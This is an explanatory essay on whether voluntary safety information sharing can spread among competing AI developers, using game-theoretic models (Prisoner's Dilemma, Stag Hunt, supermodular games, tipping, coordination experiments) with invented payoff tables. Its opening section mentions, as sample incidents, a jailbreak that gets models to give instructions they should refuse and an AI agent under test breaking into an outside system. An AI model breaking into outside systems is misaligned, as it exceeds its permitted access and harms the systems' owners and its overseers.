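# Can voluntary information sharing spread among competing AI developers? Strategic complementarity and cascades

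## What would it mean for information sharing to spread among AI developers?

Voluntary information sharing among AI developers means that companies competing to build the most capable AI systems give one another information useful for safety without being legally required to. They may share a better way to test a model, a warning about an attacker, or an account of something that went wrong. The practice spreads when one company's sharing leads another to share. Whether this can happen is a question for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

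Suppose testers at one developer discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the company's newest model to give instructions it should refuse. They also find a fix, and the same prompt may well work on competitors' models. The company can send the jailbreak and the fix to its competitors, directly or through a common body (sharing). It can publish them for customers, investors, officials and rivals to read (public disclosure). Or it can repair its own model and tell no one else (withholding). The company has the same options after an incident, such as an AI agent under test breaking into an outside system, but warning its rivals then also means admitting what happened.

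Sharing information with other developers is different from disclosing it publicly, and companies have reason to treat the two differently. In 2023 AI companies promised the White House that they would work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored the companies on those promises, counts information as shared with other companies only if it goes beyond what is disclosed publicly. Private sharing may also be easier. A forum comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, guesses that a company's lawyers and press officers would more readily approve sending sensitive safety research to other laboratories than publishing it. But publicity can also appeal to companies, since only public disclosure can win over a customer or an investor.

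### Four kinds of information

What a company gives up by sharing depends on what it shares. Safety methods are techniques for training, testing and monitoring models so that they behave as intended. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a legal study of cooperation between AI laboratories, Felstead (2025) expects that sharing these methods would speed the adoption of techniques that work and spare laboratories redundant research. A rival would therefore save time and money, while the company that paid for the research would lose any advantage in reliability it had gained. Sharing a safety method may also improve the performance of a rival's models. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on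 people's judgements of its answers and improves both safety and performance. Their paper is about rival states, but a commercial rival would benefit from the better performance too.

Incident and threat reports describe failures, near-failures, attackers and methods of attack. A rival that receives one can fix the same weakness before anyone exploits it. The company that shares it gives up little that it could have sold, but risks exposure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the industry body through which six large developers exchange safety information, warns that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. The Forum therefore separates information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from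 incident reporting, in which a defined event triggers a formal notice to an authority. It expects companies to limit what they share if sharing exposes them to reporting duties. Detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies could also reveal weaknesses that help someone steal a model. For this reason, Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, places such reports in the most sensitive class of information that government AI safety institutes might pass to one another.

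A company can also reveal the state of its capabilities: how strong its unreleased models are and how fast they are improving. This tells the rival whether it is falling behind. The sharer loses the advantage of surprise, and Thurnherr notes that leaked test results can steer competitors toward research they had not thought promising. Yet a company may want its rival to know. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose how fast to advance while safety work moves forward at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety work can support, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm can race by developing at full speed, or pace by holding its capability near the level that safety work can support. When each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, a firm that abandons pacing can build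 a bigger lead before its rival responds, so pacing becomes harder to sustain. A firm that is pacing therefore has a reason to show its rival that it is.

When a company shares capability research, the methods that make models stronger, its loss and its rival's gain are nearly the same thing, a narrower lead. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists what a lead can bring: market share, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and talent, though it adds that a first mover does not always have an advantage. The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and it restricts recipients to safety and security uses. Members have exchanged vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks under the agreement, according to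 the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. When safety and capability research overlap, a rule about use is hard to enforce, and a company deciding whether to share a safety method has to consider how much it would also improve rivals' capabilities.

Competition law can discourage any of the four. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter laboratories from working together, even if the fear has little basis. Companies may judge this risk differently. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says that OpenAI's policy chief sees no need for an antitrust waiver for the three companies' safety talks, while two US senators propose a narrow exemption for sharing information about serious threats.

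### Spillover, complementarity and cascade

When a company shares a fix, its rivals benefit too. This benefit is a spillover, and a rival that takes it without sharing anything in return is free-riding. A spillover does not by itself give the recipient a reason to share, because the recipient already has the fix. Its decision depends on its gain from sharing, which is its payoff if it shares minus its payoff if it withholds, with the other companies' choices held fixed.

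If one firm's sharing raises another firm's gain from sharing, their choices are strategic complements. For instance, a laboratory might gain more from sharing its results once a rival has begun to reply with improvements. If one firm's sharing lowers the other's gain, the choices are strategic substitutes, as when two companies know of the same flaw and a second warning adds nothing to the first.

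A cascade is a sequence in which each firm's sharing makes it worthwhile for another firm to share. A critical coalition is a group of firms whose sharing is enough to bring in all the others. Public disclosure can also spread through unraveling, in which readers take silence as bad news and firms disclose one after another to avoid suspicion. The hope that something like this could happen in AI dates back to at least 2019, when OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety*, a post accompanying the paper by Askell and colleagues, described "positive spirals", in which growing trust leads some companies to cooperate and others to follow, and negative ones, in which a loss of trust has the opposite effect.

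Economists also use the word cascade for people copying earlier choices whatever their own information suggests. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide in turn whether to adopt a practice. Adopting costs 1/2 and is worth either 1 or 0, with equal odds. Each person receives a private hint that is right with some probability above one half, and sees earlier people's choices but not their hints. The first person follows the hint. If the first two both adopt, the third adopts too, even with a discouraging hint, because the two adoptions outweigh it. The fourth person learns nothing from the third's choice, so copies as well. With hints barely better than a coin toss, the chance that copying hasn't started after ten people have decided is below 0.1 percent. If hints are right 70 percent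 of the time, the paper's formula puts the chance that people settle permanently on the wrong choice at about one in four.

In that model, no one's payoff depends on what others do. People copy because they infer that others knew something. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) reviews the thirty years of research that followed. An AI developer could fall into this pattern if it began to publish incident reports because three rivals had done so and it concluded that their lawyers must think the legal risk small. If it published because the rivals' disclosures had led its customers to expect such reports, those disclosures would have changed its incentives, and the cascade would be of the kind defined earlier. The announcements would look the same in both cases, but a practice sustained by payoffs becomes more stable as more developers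 join, while a cascade built on inference is fragile, as the 1992 paper stresses, and could end with one lawsuit that revealed the true legal risk.

### Three games between two developers

An example with two firms is enough to show how a spillover differs from complementarity, and how complementarity differs from a cascade. Askell and colleagues use a payoff table for two companies to present the choice between responsible and careless development, and the same kind of table can present the choice between sharing and withholding. The three games below use invented payoffs, which are the same for both firms, and higher numbers are better. When only one firm shares, it is the "lone sharer" and its rival is the "lone withholder".

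| Game | Both share | Lone sharer | Lone withholder | Neither shares | Gain from sharing if rival withholds | Gain from sharing if rival shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | −2 | +1 |

In Game A, a firm that withholds earns 1 if its rival also withholds and 4 if its rival shares, so the spillover is large, at 3. But the gain from sharing is −1 in either case (0 minus 1, or 3 minus 4), so withholding is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for a firm whatever the other does. The only equilibrium, a set of choices from which no firm gains by changing its own choice alone, is that neither shares. Each firm then earns 1, though each would earn 3 if both shared. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a collective action problem. If one firm decided to share on principle, its rival would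 keep withholding and earn 4.

Game B changes only the lone withholder's payoff, which is now 3.5. Free-riding is a little less profitable, perhaps because a firm that contributes nothing cannot ask follow-up questions about the fixes it receives. The gain from sharing is −1 when the rival withholds and −0.5 when the rival shares, so the two firms' choices are strategic complements. Withholding is still dominant, however, and nobody shares. A firm that shared first would lose 1, and its rival would still withhold. Someone who interviewed the two firms might wrongly conclude that a first move was all they needed, because each could truthfully say that it would be more inclined to share if the other did.

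In Game C, a firm's gain from sharing rises from −2 when the other firm doesn't share to +1 when it does, so there are two equilibria. If both firms share, a firm that stops drops from 4 to 3. If neither shares, a firm that starts alone drops from 2 to 0. Game theorists call this structure a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together. If neither firm is sharing and one starts where the other can see it, the second firm does better by sharing too. This is a one-step cascade. With more firms, each step has to turn the next firm's gain from negative to positive, as discussed in a later section. A cascade therefore requires complementarity, but Game B shows that complementarity alone is not enough.

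The games also show why a large spillover is poor evidence that sharing will spread. A rival's sharing raises a firm's gain from sharing by the spillover the firm gets if it shares minus the spillover it gets if it withholds. This difference is 0 in Game A (3 − 3), 0.5 in Game B (3 − 2.5) and 3 in Game C (4 − 1). The withholder's spillover is smallest in Game C, the only game in which sharing can last. The spread of sharing therefore depends on whether a rival's information is worth more to a company that shares than to one that withholds.

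Askell and colleagues let *p* stand for the probability that a company assigns to its rival's cooperation, which here measures trust, and hold that the company should cooperate if it expects a higher payoff from doing so than from refusing. In Game A, the expected gain from sharing is −1 whatever *p* is. In Game B it is −1 + 0.5*p*, which never rises above −0.5. In Game C it is −2 + 3*p*, which is positive once *p* exceeds two thirds, so a spiral of growing trust can start sharing. In Games A and B, companies could trust each other completely and still withhold, and only a change in the payoffs would help.

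Some changes in payoffs do more than others to help sharing spread. If the lone withholder in Game B earned 2.5 instead of 3.5, a firm would gain 0.5 by sharing when its rival does, and Game B would become a Stag Hunt. Protecting the first mover, say with a legal shield for companies that report incidents, has a different effect. If this raised the lone sharer's payoff in Game A from 0 to 2, a firm would gain 1 by sharing when its rival withholds, but would still lose 1 by sharing when its rival shares. The choices would then be substitutes, so one company would share while the other free-rides, and more trust would make each less willing to go first. Askell and colleagues note this exception for games of this type.

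Real companies also interact repeatedly, which a single-round game leaves out. Askell and colleagues point out that the threat of future retaliation reduces what a company gains by exploiting its rival now, and that a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can come to resemble a Stag Hunt. Two developers whose payoffs at any one time look like Game A may therefore face something closer to Game C over several years, provided that each can tell whether the other has been withholding information.

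## When does one firm's decision to share bring the others along?

The cascade in Game C, the Stag Hunt, ended after one step because there were only two firms. Among five or six developers, a cascade can take more steps, but it can also stop partway. Game theorists study these longer chains with supermodular games, in which no player wants to do less because another does more.

Supermodular games are defined by increasing differences. Let *g*(*S*) be a firm's gain from sharing when *S* is the set of other firms that already share. The firm's payoff has increasing differences if *g*(*S*) never falls when another firm joins *S*. This is strategic complementarity for any number of firms, and it is enough to make the game supermodular if each firm only chooses between sharing and withholding. If a firm makes several choices at once, such as how many incidents to report and in how much detail,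 doing more of one must also not make it less willing to do more of the other. *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024), a survey of the field, traces the mathematics to Donald Topkis in the late 1970s, and its use in economics to Xavier Vives and to Paul Milgrom and John Roberts.

### The lowest and the highest equilibrium

*Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) proves the central theorem, that every supermodular game has a lowest and a highest equilibrium. The proof shows how to find them.

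If no firm is sharing at first, every firm with a positive gain from sharing will begin. This can only raise the gains of the remaining firms, so some of them may then begin too. Firms that have started won't want to stop, because their own gains can't have fallen. The process ends when no remaining firm has a positive gain. No firm then wants to change its choice, so the result is an equilibrium. It is the lowest equilibrium, because every firm that shares in it also shares in every other equilibrium. The firms that began in the first round would share whatever the others did, those that began in the second would share whenever the first-round firms do, and the same reasoning covers each later round. If every firm shares at first and firms drop out when their gain is negative, the process ends at the highest equilibrium.

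The lowest equilibrium is therefore as far as sharing can spread without outside help, and the highest is the most sharing the same firms could sustain once they reached it. If the two are the same, the firms end up at the same level of sharing wherever they start.

This step-by-step process assumes that each firm expects its rivals to repeat their last choice. Milgrom and Roberts object that this makes the players foolish, since their forecasts can be wrong again and again without their noticing. They show that the theorem holds without this assumption. Under a wide range of learning rules, including Bayesian learning and several simpler methods (Chen and Gazzale 2004), behaviour ends up between the lowest and the highest equilibrium. Vives had also shown that a supermodular game stays supermodular when players have private information about their payoffs, so developers would not need to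 know one another's legal exposure for the theorem to apply. But the lowest and highest equilibria can be so far apart that the theorem rules out very little. In Game C it rules out nothing, because "neither shares" is the lowest equilibrium and "both share" is the highest.

The theory also predicts that if something raises every firm's gain from sharing, such as legal protection for incident reports, the lowest and highest equilibria will both contain at least as much sharing as before. Either may stay the same if the change is too small to lead another firm to share.

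Milgrom and Roberts give a condition under which every firm does at least as well in an equilibrium with more sharing as in one with less: a firm that withholds must never be worse off when others share more. Without it, more sharing could leave some firms worse off. Under this condition, a firm that withholds in both equilibria does at least as well in the one with more sharing. A firm that shares in both gains at least as much as a withholder would, because increasing differences make the spillover to a sharer at least as large. A firm that withholds in the first equilibrium but shares in the one with more sharing could have kept withholding and been no worse off, so if it chose to share, it must do at least as well.

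The condition can fail because some firms may lose when others share. A developer with a poor safety record, for example, might prefer that nobody publish incident reports, since its own silence would then attract no attention. In a similar example in the 1990 paper, the equilibrium with the widest adoption of a new technology is the one least liked by firms that did well with the old one. When some firms gain from others' sharing and other firms lose, the best equilibrium for the first group is the worst for the second. The firms that lose then have reason to resist a cascade, even if they would join one.

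### A chain of five firms

Suppose five developers each gain 2*m* − *k* from sharing, where *m* is the number of other firms that share and *k* is the firm's reluctance, which might reflect its legal exposure or the lead it stands to lose. The firms differ only in *k*, which takes the values −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7. The numbers are invented, like those in the two-firm games.

| Firm | *k* | Gain if no one else shares | Gain once the firms above it share | Gain if all the others share |
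|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | −5 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | −7 | 1 | 1 |

Firm 1 gains by sharing even if nobody follows, so it shares first. Firm 2's gain from sharing then rises from −1 to 1, and it joins. With two firms sharing, firm 3's gain is 4 − 3 = 1, and firms 4 and 5 follow in the same way. The only equilibrium is for all five firms to share, though four of them would have lost by going first.

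If firm 2's *k* rises from 1 to 2.5 and nothing else changes, firm 1 still starts sharing, but firm 2's gain is now 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so it stays out. Firms 3, 4 and 5 have gains of −1, −3 and −5 with only one firm sharing, so they stay out too, and the process stops at one firm. If all five were already sharing, none would want to leave, and firm 2 would have a gain of 5.5. The game now has two equilibria, one in which firm 1 shares alone and one in which everyone shares.

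A small payment would be enough to move the firms from one to the other. If someone pays firm 2 slightly more than 0.5 to share for one step, firm 3's gain becomes 1 and it joins. Firm 2's own gain is then 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, so it needs no further payment, and firms 4 and 5 follow. Paying firm 3, 4 or 5 to go next would also work, because each firm's sharing adds the same 2 to every other firm's gain, but it would cost 1, 3 or 5 instead of 0.5. Firm 2 might not need the money. If it expects firm 3 to follow, it can accept a loss of 0.5 for one step and recover it in the next. It holds back because it is unsure that firm 3 will follow, and firm 3 may be unsure about firm 4.

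The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of fragility in 1978, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He imagined a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person has a threshold of 0, the next has 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person would riot, and a newspaper would describe a very different crowd, even though the other 99 people were the same.

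The five developers are a small version of Granovetter's crowd. They initially need 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 rivals to share before they will, and the change to firm 2 raises its requirement from 1 to 2. Average reluctance rises only from 3 to 3.3, so a survey of the five firms' willingness to share would show almost no difference. A forecaster would need to know whether any firm is ready to go second, third or fourth, which average attitudes do not reveal. A failed first move is also weak evidence against sharing, because the lack of a firm ready to move at just one step could have stopped it.

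### Who has to move?

The economists Geoffrey Heal and Howard Kunreuther studied the same problem in airline security. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. Terrorists had checked in the bag containing it with another airline in Malta, and nobody inspected the bag when it changed planes at Frankfurt and London. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther 2003) models airlines that can pay to screen the bags they load themselves but cannot screen bags from other carriers. Screening is worth less to an airline if another carrier's bag may still destroy its plane, so each airline that starts screening raises the others' gain from doing so. Heal and Kunreuther point out that, unlike a Prisoner's Dilemma, this situation may have two equilibria, one in which every airline screens and one in which none does.

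Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security*, give an example with three airlines, in which an explosion costs 1,000. If airline 1 or 2 does not screen, then on each trip it has a 0.1 chance of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane and, for each other airline, a 0.1 chance of loading a bomb that destroys that airline's plane. For airline 3, these chances are 0.2 and 0.3. Screening costs 85 each for airlines 1 and 2, and 200 for airline 3.

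If the other airlines posed no risk, airline 1 would save an expected 100 by screening. When the others do not screen, there is a 37 percent chance that a transferred bomb destroys its plane anyway, so the saving falls to 63, less than the cost of 85. Airline 2 is in the same position. Airline 3 would save 162, less than its cost of 200, so nobody screens. If a regulator or trade association makes airline 3 screen, the saving for each of the other two rises to 90 and both begin screening. The expected cost to each of them falls from 433 to 85, so they could pay airline 3 to go first and still be better off. Airline 3's expected cost also falls, from 352 to 200. Screening by airline 1 or 2 alone would not have made it worthwhile for the other to screen, because neither adds enough danger.

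This is tipping, in which a change by one player brings in all the rest at once. A small adjustment turns the example into a cascade. If screening costs airline 2 95 instead of 85, airline 3's decision brings in only airline 1, for which the saving of 90 still exceeds the cost. With both of them screening, airline 2's saving rises to 100, and it joins as well. (The 2004 paper has airlines 1 and 2 move in the opposite order, but its own numbers imply this one.)

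Heal and Kunreuther (2006), in *Supermodularity and Tipping*, generalise the example. Suppose that payoffs have increasing differences and that "nobody acts" and "everybody acts" are both equilibria. They prove that some group of players, a critical coalition, can then always tip the rest, though it might have to include everyone but one. To find how small the coalition can be, they add the simplifying assumption that when player *i* acts, it adds a fixed amount Δ*i* to every other player's gain from acting, whoever else is acting. The smallest critical coalition then consists of the players with the largest Δ, added in descending order until their total is large enough to overcome the reluctance of everyone outside.

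A cascade continues only if the latest player to join adds at least as much incentive to share as the next one still lacks. In the five-firm example, every Δ is 2. The 2 that firm 1 added was enough when firm 2 lacked 1, but not after the change, when firm 2 lacked 2.5.

Δ measures a player's effect on other players' incentives, which may not match the player's size or the total benefit it gives them. A developer that published every fix it found might have a large spillover but a Δ of zero, because its rivals would gain just as much if they withheld their own fixes. A developer that discussed its test results only with companies that shared theirs might have a large Δ despite a smaller spillover. Looking for a critical coalition among AI developers would therefore mean looking for the companies whose participation makes others want to participate, and these may not be the companies with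 the most to teach.

Heal and Kunreuther also claim that the cheapest critical coalition is always one of the smallest, and they repeat this in *Modeling Interdependent Risks* (2007). The claim is right if all players are equally reluctant, because a smaller coalition then requires fewer payments. But their proof shows only that the cheapest coalition has no member it could do without, and a different coalition could still have fewer members. Suppose a large developer would lose 10 by sharing alone, but its sharing would add 6 to every other firm's gain. Four small developers would lose 4, 4, 5 and 5 by sharing alone, and each would add 3 to the others' gains. Paying the large developer 10 to share would bring in all four small ones. Paying the two least reluctant small developers 4 each would also bring in everyone, for a total of 8, because their combined 6 would persuade the other two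 small developers to share, and the four together would add 12, enough to bring in the large one. Someone trying to start sharing in AI might therefore do better to begin with two smaller, less reluctant laboratories than with the market leader.

Hostile outsiders can make tipping easier. Terrorists prefer airlines with weak security, so as more airlines adopt screening, the rest become more likely targets and have a further reason to adopt it too. Attackers who steal models or look for jailbreaks might likewise turn to developers outside a threat exchange, provided the exchange shares its warnings only with members.

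The same framework includes problems in which tipping cannot happen, such as research. Suppose a firm can pay for research with a probability *p* of producing a discovery worth *G*, and its rival gets the discovery too. If the rival does no research, the firm's own research is worth *pG*. If the rival also does research and succeeds with probability *q*, the firm's research is worth only *p*(1 − *q*)*G*, because the firm may get the discovery free from its rival. Each firm that invests therefore makes the others less willing to invest. Similarly, a developer that expects its rivals to solve a safety problem and publish the solution has less reason to work on that problem. This example is about producing knowledge, and sharing existing knowledge has different benefits and drawbacks. But it shows that the mathematics of tipping applies only when there are increasing differences.

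### Which equilibrium will they play?

When everyone sharing and no one sharing are both equilibria, the theory so far doesn't predict which one the firms will reach. Heal and Kunreuther say the same about the airlines in their model. A firm that shares because it expects the others to may lose more than it hoped to gain if they don't. That risk could keep firms from reaching the equilibrium that is best for all of them, even though John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 theory of how players select an equilibrium gave priority to that one.

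Harsanyi and Selten's concept of risk dominance captures this danger. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, the risk-dominant choice is the better one for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to make either choice. In Game C, sharing is the better choice only if a firm thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to share, so withholding is risk-dominant, even though both firms would earn more if both shared.

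*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, 1993) gives a reason to expect the risk-dominant outcome. It assumes that each player observes the payoffs with a slightly different small error. To apply this to Game C, we can add an amount *t* to a firm's gain from sharing, so that the gain is *t* − 2 if its rival withholds and *t* + 1 if its rival shares. Game C itself has *t* = 0. The amount *t* might represent how lenient regulators will be toward firms that disclose incidents, which each firm's lawyers estimate separately.

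If a firm's estimate of *t* is below −1, it withholds no matter what it expects its rival to do. If its estimate is slightly above −1, its rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, and a rival with a lower estimate probably withholds. The firm therefore gives its rival at most about an even chance of sharing. Its expected gain from sharing is then at most *t* − 2 + 1.5, or *t* − 0.5, which is negative, so it withholds too. The same reasoning then applies to a firm with a slightly higher estimate, and so on until *t* reaches 0.5. A similar argument runs downward from *t* = 2, above which sharing is always best, and also stops at 0.5. This leaves one equilibrium instead of two, in which firms share if their estimates are above 0.5 and withhold if they are below. In Game C, with *t* = 0, both withhold.

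The argument extends to larger groups. Suppose each of five identical firms gains 2*m* − *k* from sharing, where *m* is the number of rivals that share, and each sees *k* with a small error. A firm at the cutoff cannot tell where its estimate ranks among the five, so it regards any number of sharing rivals from zero to four as equally likely. The average is two, which makes its expected gain 4 − *k*, so the firms share if *k* is below 4. If each firm were certain that the others would share, everyone sharing would be an equilibrium for any *k* up to 8, but small errors in their estimates are enough to prevent it when *k* is between 4 and 8.

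People do not follow this reasoning closely. In *An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, subjects responded less to private uncertainty about the payoffs than to uncertainty about how many people were playing, and their behaviour was further from the theoretical prediction when the uncertainty was about payoffs. The cutoff of 0.5 is more useful as a warning that doubt can affect decisions than as a forecast of what two companies would do.

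### What people do in the laboratory

The best-known experiments on this problem are in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes them in detail. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University played a game in which each person chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Each player earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 times their own effort. After each round, the experimenters usually announced only the lowest effort.

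Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. Everyone choosing the same level was an equilibrium at every level from 1 to 7, so the theorem about lowest and highest equilibria ruled out none of them. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. A player who expected everyone else to choose 7 did best by choosing 7 too, so no one had any reason to free-ride.

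The large groups nevertheless did badly. Efforts varied widely in the first round and then fell quickly. Within ten rounds 72 percent of the subjects had reached the lowest effort, which was the most common choice in every group in the tenth round. When the experimenters then made effort free, 84 percent immediately chose the highest effort, 7, and 96 percent had reached it by the fifth round, so the subjects understood how the game worked. But when the cost came back, 84 percent dropped to the lowest effort within five rounds.

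Crawford attributes this to strategic uncertainty, meaning doubt about what the others will do even when everybody knows the payoffs. The effect of this doubt depends heavily on the number of players. Suppose a player thinks that each of the others will independently choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is then better than choosing 1 only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is above one half. The player therefore needs to be just over 50 percent sure of a single partner, but about 95 percent sure of each player when there are 15 others.

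The experimenters also had some of the same subjects play in pairs, with the cost of effort in place. Most pairs who stayed together worked up to the highest effort, 7, while subjects who met a new partner every round did not settle on it. In a fixed pair, a player can choose 7, accept a poor payoff for a round or two, and wait for the partner to respond. Di Girolamo (2015) compared groups of three and six over ten rounds of the same kind of game and found, as several earlier studies had, that the smaller groups coordinated more easily.

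Frontier AI developers resemble the fixed pairs more than the groups of 16. There are few of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and they can talk, which the students could not. Still, the Frontier Model Forum's exchange has six large developers, and by the same calculation each would need to be about 87 percent sure that each of the other five will cooperate. This applies only if one defector can ruin the result for everyone, as in the minimum-effort game. A promise of confidentiality meets that condition, because a single leak exposes what the members have shared. An exchange of jailbreaks mostly doesn't, because if five companies contribute and the sixth doesn't, the five still have one another's warnings. The experiments with large groups probably underestimate how likely cooperation is in such an exchange.

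Van Huyck and his colleagues ran a different game in 1991 that may be a closer match. Groups of nine chose efforts as before, but payoffs depended on the group's median effort and on how close each player was to it, so one person's low effort could not lower everyone's payoff. The groups usually stayed at the median they reached in the first round. If developers follow what most of the industry does, a low level of sharing could persist because it came first, even if all of them would prefer a higher one.

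In the five-firm example, one payment to firm 2 starts a cascade that then sustains itself, because each new member makes the next more willing to join and a firm that hesitates does not undo the others' gains. In the minimum-effort game, by contrast, a temporary subsidy that made effort free brought nearly everyone to the highest effort, but one exception in a group of 16 is enough to keep the minimum low, and the gains did not last once the subsidy ended. A one-time push is therefore more promising for exchanges in which a few members can benefit without the rest, such as warnings about attackers, than for agreements that fail when one member breaks them.

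## Does a rival's sharing make it more profitable to share?

The chain of five developers in the last section relied on the assumption that each firm's sharing adds 2 to every other firm's gain from sharing. Economists instead derive this effect from models of a market in which firms sell products, choose prices or quantities, and share information only if it raises their profits. A rival's sharing raises a firm's gain from sharing in some of these models, lowers it in others, and has no effect in the rest.

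### Forecasts of demand and costs

The oldest models concern ordinary business information. Two firms are unsure of something that affects their profits, such as next year's demand, and each will receive its own imperfect forecast. Each firm decides whether to commit to sharing its forecast, perhaps through a trade association, before the forecast arrives, so the decision reveals nothing about the forecast. The firms then compete by choosing either how much to produce (quantity competition, or Cournot) or what price to charge (price competition, or Bertrand).

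Xavier Vives solved the case of uncertain demand in *Duopoly information equilibrium* (1984). If the products are substitutes, meaning that customers can use one in place of the other, sharing is a dominant strategy under price competition and withholding is dominant under quantity competition. The result reverses for products that customers use together, like printers and ink. In *Information transmission* (1986), Esther Gal-Or studied uncertain costs, where each firm's forecast is about its own costs alone. She found that firms share under quantity competition and withhold under price competition, the opposite of Vives's result for substitutes.

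These findings looked like a jumble until Raith (1996) built a general model that contains almost all the earlier ones as special cases. Vives summarises the results in a chapter of Konkurrensverket's *The Pros and Cons*, a 2006 conference volume from the Swedish competition authority. For substitutes they come to this:

| What the firms are unsure of | Quantity competition | Price competition |
|---|---|---|
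| Demand that is common to both | Withhold | Share |
| Each firm's own demand, which it learns exactly | Share | Share |
| Each firm's own costs | Share | Withhold |

Every entry in the table is a dominant strategy. *On the robustness of concealing cost information in oligopoly* solves Raith's model again and finds that withholding is dominant in the bottom right case for any number of firms. This had been in doubt for markets with more than two firms.

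In *Information sharing in oligopoly*, Currarini and Feri explain most of the table with two effects that Raith identified. When a firm shares information, its rivals may learn about the sharer's situation, which raises the sharer's expected profit. They may also learn about their own situation, which helps the sharer if the firms compete on price and hurts it if they compete on quantity. A forecast of common demand tells rivals about both, and under quantity competition the harm outweighs the benefit. Price competition with uncertain costs is an exception to this account.

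Two examples with invented numbers show how little a rival's choice matters in these models. In both, two firms sell identical products and choose quantities, and the price falls by 1 for every unit that either firm adds. In the first example, each firm's unit cost is equally likely to be 6 above or 6 below its average, independently of the other firm's cost. In the second, common demand has a variance of 54, and so does the error in each firm's forecast. The table gives the extra profit each firm expects from reacting to its information, compared with what it would earn if costs and demand were always average.

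| Unsure of | Both share | Lone sharer | Lone withholder | Neither shares | Gain from sharing if rival withholds | Gain from sharing if rival shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own costs | 20 | 16 | 13 | 9 | +7 | +7 |
| Common demand | 4 | 3 | 5.25 | 4.32 | −1.32 | −1.25 |

In the cost example, a firm with low costs produces 3 units more than average if its rival doesn't know about them. If the rival does know, it cuts output by 2, and the low-cost firm produces 4 more than average. A high-cost firm that shares produces 4 less than average instead of 3 less, but the sales it gives up would have earned little, so sharing pays on average. The spillover from a rival's sharing is 4 whether the firm shares (20 − 16) or withholds (13 − 9). The gain from sharing is therefore 7 whether or not the rival shares. Each firm shares regardless of what the other does, and the two choices are neither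 complements nor substitutes.

In the demand example, a firm that reveals a forecast of strong demand leads its rival to produce more, which lowers the price just when the firm hoped to profit. Sharing reduces the firm's profit by 1.32 if the rival withholds and by 1.25 if the rival shares. The smaller loss when the rival shares makes the choices strategic complements, but sharing is unprofitable in both cases, so both firms withhold, as in Game B from the first section. They are better off withholding, since each earns 4.32 when both withhold and 4 when both share.

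The term "strategic complements" can mislead readers interested in cascades, because Vives and others use it for firms' market actions rather than their decisions to share information. Prices are usually complements, meaning that a firm gains more from raising its price when its rival has raised its own. Firms whose prices are complements share forecasts of common demand because sharing is a dominant strategy, which makes each firm better off sharing whatever its rival does. Their decisions to share are therefore not necessarily complements, and no firm is waiting for another to begin.

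A rule about who may receive information can make a firm's gain from sharing depend on whether its rival shares. In the models above, each firm receives whatever its rival shares, even if it gives nothing. Kirby (1988) points out that some trade associations sell their figures to anyone who pays, while others give them only to firms that contribute, an arrangement known as quid pro quo. Under that rule, a firm in the cost example gains nothing by contributing alone, since its rival may not see the contribution. If the rival contributes, the firm gains 11 by contributing too, because it earns 20 instead of 9. The rule therefore makes the two decisions complements without any change in the market.

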